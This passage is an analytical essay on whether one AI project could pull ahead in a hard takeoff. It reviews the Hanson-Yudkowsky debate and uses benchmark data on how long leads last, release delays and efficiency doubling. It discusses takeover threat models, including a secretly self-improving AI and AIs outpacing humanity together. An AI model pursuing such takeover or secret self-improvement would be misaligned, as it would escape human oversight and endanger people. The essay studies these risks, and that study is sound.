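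Checking results may become the next slow step. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. In AI research, mistakes may be harder to catch, because there is often no proof to check and the only test is another experiment. If agents propose a hundred improvements a week and a team can properly test ten, agents that are better at proposing improvements will mostly add to the untested proposals until they can also tell which ten to test.

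## Whether one system could pull ahead of the rest

When AI speeds up a company's research, the company gains an advantage over every rival without equally good AI. Many accounts of a hard takeoff assume that this advantage compounds until one project is stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would make the takeoff local as well as fast.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks in 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, about whether one AI system could pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky noticed that most critics of a hard takeoff objected to its speed, but Hanson could imagine AI as a whole growing very quickly. He could not imagine one project leaving all the others behind, and near the end of the debate he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. An overview with the same title,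 by Dai and Crowley, lists two sequels, a live debate in June 2011 and a 2014 post by Hanson.

### Engelbart as a test case

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It secretly uses them to make better and better tools, and plans to emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

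The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at thinking, and so better at designing computer tools. Engelbart's team built a working system, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

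Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Most of the hard work of thinking happens in parts of the brain that no word processor can improve. If Engelbart overestimated the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, a hoped-for improvement of 20% was really 2%. His team also depended on the outside world for nearly all its technology. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, working 50% faster raises its overall rate of progress by only 0.5%.

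The same calculation applies to an AI company. If a share s of the progress it uses comes from its own work, and AI makes that work m times as fast, the company's overall pace rises by a factor of 1 − s + s·m. To double its overall pace, AI would have to make the company's own work 101 times as fast if s is 1%, but only three times as fast if s is 50%. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to take over more and more of the work that outsiders had done, which would raise s as well as m.

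His reply explains why Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about an AI that can do research itself. The failure is better evidence about how far early insight can take a small team, because Engelbart had many of the right ideas long before anyone else and his team still did not pull ahead.

### Yudkowsky's case for a lone leader

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the general design of a mind, rather than on the knowledge stored in it. He also thought that good architecture came mostly from deep insights, so a small group that found them could build a mind able to learn everything else.

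Yudkowsky expected an AI's gains to stay within that AI. If two AIs with different designs see the same apple, each forms a concept of it in its own internal format, so neither can use the other's thoughts directly. Programmers in 2008 could get databases of examples for a new AI to learn from, but they did not buy ready-made learning. Yudkowsky argued that improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade. AIs clever enough to translate such improvements for one another would already understand AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

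A lone AI would also have little need to trade. Yudkowsky compared a machine that could do biology research but nothing else to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He argued that human skill at research draws on so many parts of the mind that a machine with the same skill should be able to learn many other jobs. He therefore did not expect specialised AIs that depended on one another.

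To show how unstable a race could become, he imagined simulated researchers running at ten thousand times human speed. A lead of fifty minutes would give them almost a year of extra thinking, which they could use to make themselves even faster. He did not believe in this particular future, but he thought that in general a small lead is worth more to a project that controls more of its own supply chain.

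Yudkowsky also distinguished races by whether sharing results is necessary, or sufficient, to stop anyone from getting far ahead. In a smooth race, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. In a steep race, somebody does unless the participants share their results. In a race with cliffs, one discovery can give its owner the option of taking over the world, however much everyone shared beforehand. He classed nanotechnology as a steep race and AI as a race with cliffs.

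Yudkowsky didn't think a local takeoff had to happen in a week, and said that one lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson thought that content mattered far more than architecture. He used "content" to mean a mind's many small parts, including its facts, skills and habits of attention. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design would produce human-level intelligence.

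In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Hanson argued that anyone who discovered a deep theory of cities could make trillions by building a better one, but that nobody worries about this because cities work well by getting a huge number of details right. He expected minds to improve in the same gradual way. He calculated that even twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough for one small project to overtake the world.

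Hanson also listed conditions that narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Information leaks out, common standards make the leaks easier to use, and companies that buy from one another share in one another's success. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry spread to many peoples. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily by then.

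After reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson asked how one small project could invent better software faster than everyone else combined, when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can. He argued that if good software makes it easier to write more good software, that should help outsiders nearly as much as the project. Secrecy would stop others from building on the project's inventions, but the project would also lose the revenue from selling them. As an analogy, Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and would use iron and coal, and who might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

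Hanson later supported this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* with evidence that progress is rarely "lumpy". He said that no academic field advances in a few big steps, as measured by citations per paper, and that most innovation consists of many small improvements. But citations are a poor guide here because they measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much it improves a machine. In the same conversation, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom looked like earlier ones. Progress since then has made that forecast less plausible. The forecast is separate from his view of locality, but both rest on his belief that AI needs a slow accumulation of details.

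### General ability and partial leads

Hanson wrote in 2008 that a lone AI would be less of a concern if intelligence were multidimensional. Suppose, for example, that a piece of research takes people 50 days of programming and 50 days of designing experiments. One company's AI is twice as fast as people at programming, a rival's is twice as fast at designing experiments, and each does the other job at human speed. Either company would need 75 days alone, but together they would need only 50 if each did the job its AI is faster at, so a company that cut itself off would fall behind companies that traded. If one company's AI instead had a general ability that made it ten times as fast at both jobs, it could finish alone in 10 days and would gain little from its rival's help.

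The general factor in benchmark scores does not show which of these pictures is right. Hanson pointed out in 2014 that people would show such a factor even if their minds consisted of independent modules, because most tasks use many modules at once. Suppose each AI has 100 modules whose quality varies independently, and each task uses a random 70 of them. Two tasks then share about 49 modules, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.7, close to the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks. Yet no AI has a single ability that would raise all its scores if improved. Doubling the quality of one module would raise scores by only about 1% on average, and to lead in everything, an AI would need better versions of most of the 100 modules.

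One reply is that a better learning method might improve all hundred modules at once. Training a large model does seem to work somewhat like this. A local takeoff also doesn't require a lead in everything, because a large enough lead in AI research would suffice.

Leads among the best models have been limited to some tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, published results on 100 long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. But the two models tied at 53 on the company's overall index, according to a copy of its announcement in The Code, so Fable must have scored higher on other tests.

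### Large general models

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how developers would build general AI. Hanson admired Lenat's hand-coded Cyc and expected software to improve module by module. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks. He also mocked the idea of raising enough venture capital to buy a computer as powerful as a brain and running the best available neural networks on it. AI companies have since succeeded with an approach quite close to the one he mocked.

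The success of large general models favours Yudkowsky on the main point. They gained their wide range of abilities from one learning method applied to enormous amounts of data, and no collection of hand-built modules came close. But much of that data is text recording what people had worked out over centuries. Hanson was right when he told Yudkowsky in 2008 that an AI would have to inherit large parts of this human heritage, though he wrongly thought that hand-coding was a promising way to supply it.

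Architecture also mattered, but it did not produce a single leader. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. It was the sort of simple, powerful idea that Yudkowsky had in mind. But a short paper was enough to describe it, so rivals could copy it, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model the following year. A similarly simple idea found by a small team could also spread to rivals unless the team kept it secret.

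AI systems can also share more with each other than Yudkowsky expected. They still can't generally exchange internal concepts, but they all read and write ordinary language and code. One model can learn from another's answers or run a program that another wrote.

The leading companies rely on outside suppliers for chips and pay for research partly by selling access to their models, much as Hanson would have predicted. But the trade-off he described between secrecy and revenue is less strict than it seemed, because a company can sell one model and keep a better one for its own research.

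### How long leads last

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year. Every later leader has lost first place much sooner. Among them, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for just over three months.

These figures understate how long a company can lead, because it may overtake its own model. OpenAI scored 157.9 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, for example, and 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. The time other developers take to match a score is more informative. The table gives examples from Epoch's data, including two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

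| Earlier model | Score | Later model from another developer | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April 2026) | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | 154.7 | Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 153.4 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026, open-weight) | 152.7 | 7 months |
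| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 150.0 | DeepSeek v4 Pro (DeepSeek, April 2026, open-weight) | 149.7 | 8½ months |

The delays are approximate, since Epoch's range of uncertainty for GLM-5.2 runs from 149 to 160, which covers most of the gap between the bottom and top of the table. Still, the pattern fits Hanson's expectation that capabilities spread, and it does not appear to show one project pulling far ahead of the others.

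Later scores show a wider spread. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The same month it gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44, which is 21 points below Fable 5.2. If the scores from the two months are comparable, 44 is also below the 53 that the two leaders had shared in September. Two companies were competing closely for first place, but Meta, though very rich, was further behind.

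Falling costs spread older capabilities more widely. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Some costs have fallen even faster: in less than eighteen months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

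This makes it hard for anyone to keep a particular level of ability to themselves for long. It does less to help others catch up with the leader, because the leader can use the same savings to run more copies of its own best AI.

### When a few months are enough

A delay of a few months matters more when AI improves faster. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every D months and a rival is always L months behind, the leader's software is 2^(L/D) times as efficient as the rival's.

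| Time for efficiency to double | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lead | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times | over a billion times |

The top row uses Forethought's 2025 estimate of the doubling time. Suppose the leader owns a tenth of the world's AI chips and its rivals own the rest. If the leader's software is 8 times as efficient as theirs, it can do 0.8 units of AI work for every 0.9 its rivals do together. If its software is 128 times as efficient, it can do 12.8 units. A seven-month lead, which makes little difference today, could therefore give one company most of the world's AI labour.

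The record so far comes from a period of relatively slow doubling, so it can't show that the leader's advantage would stay small in a takeoff. For the advantage to stay small, results would have to spread faster as research sped up. Some probably would, since a rival's AI might reconstruct a new method from a hint in days instead of months. Other ways to catch up, such as hiring a competitor's staff or building a data centre, would take about as long as they do now.

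### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public scores also depend on when companies release their models, which can be long after they build them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, according to the dates in Epoch's table. That wait of nearly four months was longer than any model's lead since GPT-4's. Epoch also lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026, as unreleased and gives no score for it. By late 2026 the leading companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, and OpenAI's mathematical results of October came from one of these stronger models.

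If every company waited four months to release its models, the public ranking would still be in the right order. But if the leader waited nine months and its closest rival only one, their public models could tie while the leader was eight months ahead. A rival that waited longer could also be stronger than it looked.

This gap in the evidence is largest in the case that worried Yudkowsky, in which one company's AI begins to improve itself rapidly. That company would have a strong reason to use its best model for research and keep it away from competitors. Close public scores are good evidence that no company has a large lead in the models it sells, but much weaker evidence about the models it keeps internal. METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data came closer to measuring the latter, but it covered only one company.

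### A takeoff that several companies share

Even if Hanson is right that no project would pull far ahead, a hard takeoff could still happen. Yudkowsky told him it was much easier to argue that AIs would not pull ahead of one another than that they would not pull ahead of people. AIs that traded improvements could all become more capable together, while human brains stayed as they were. Yudkowsky compared humanity in such an economy to a country that can't adopt any new technology.

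Hanson replied that AIs would still need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to threaten those institutions by attacking people. This argument is about whether people would be safe, not how fast AI would improve.
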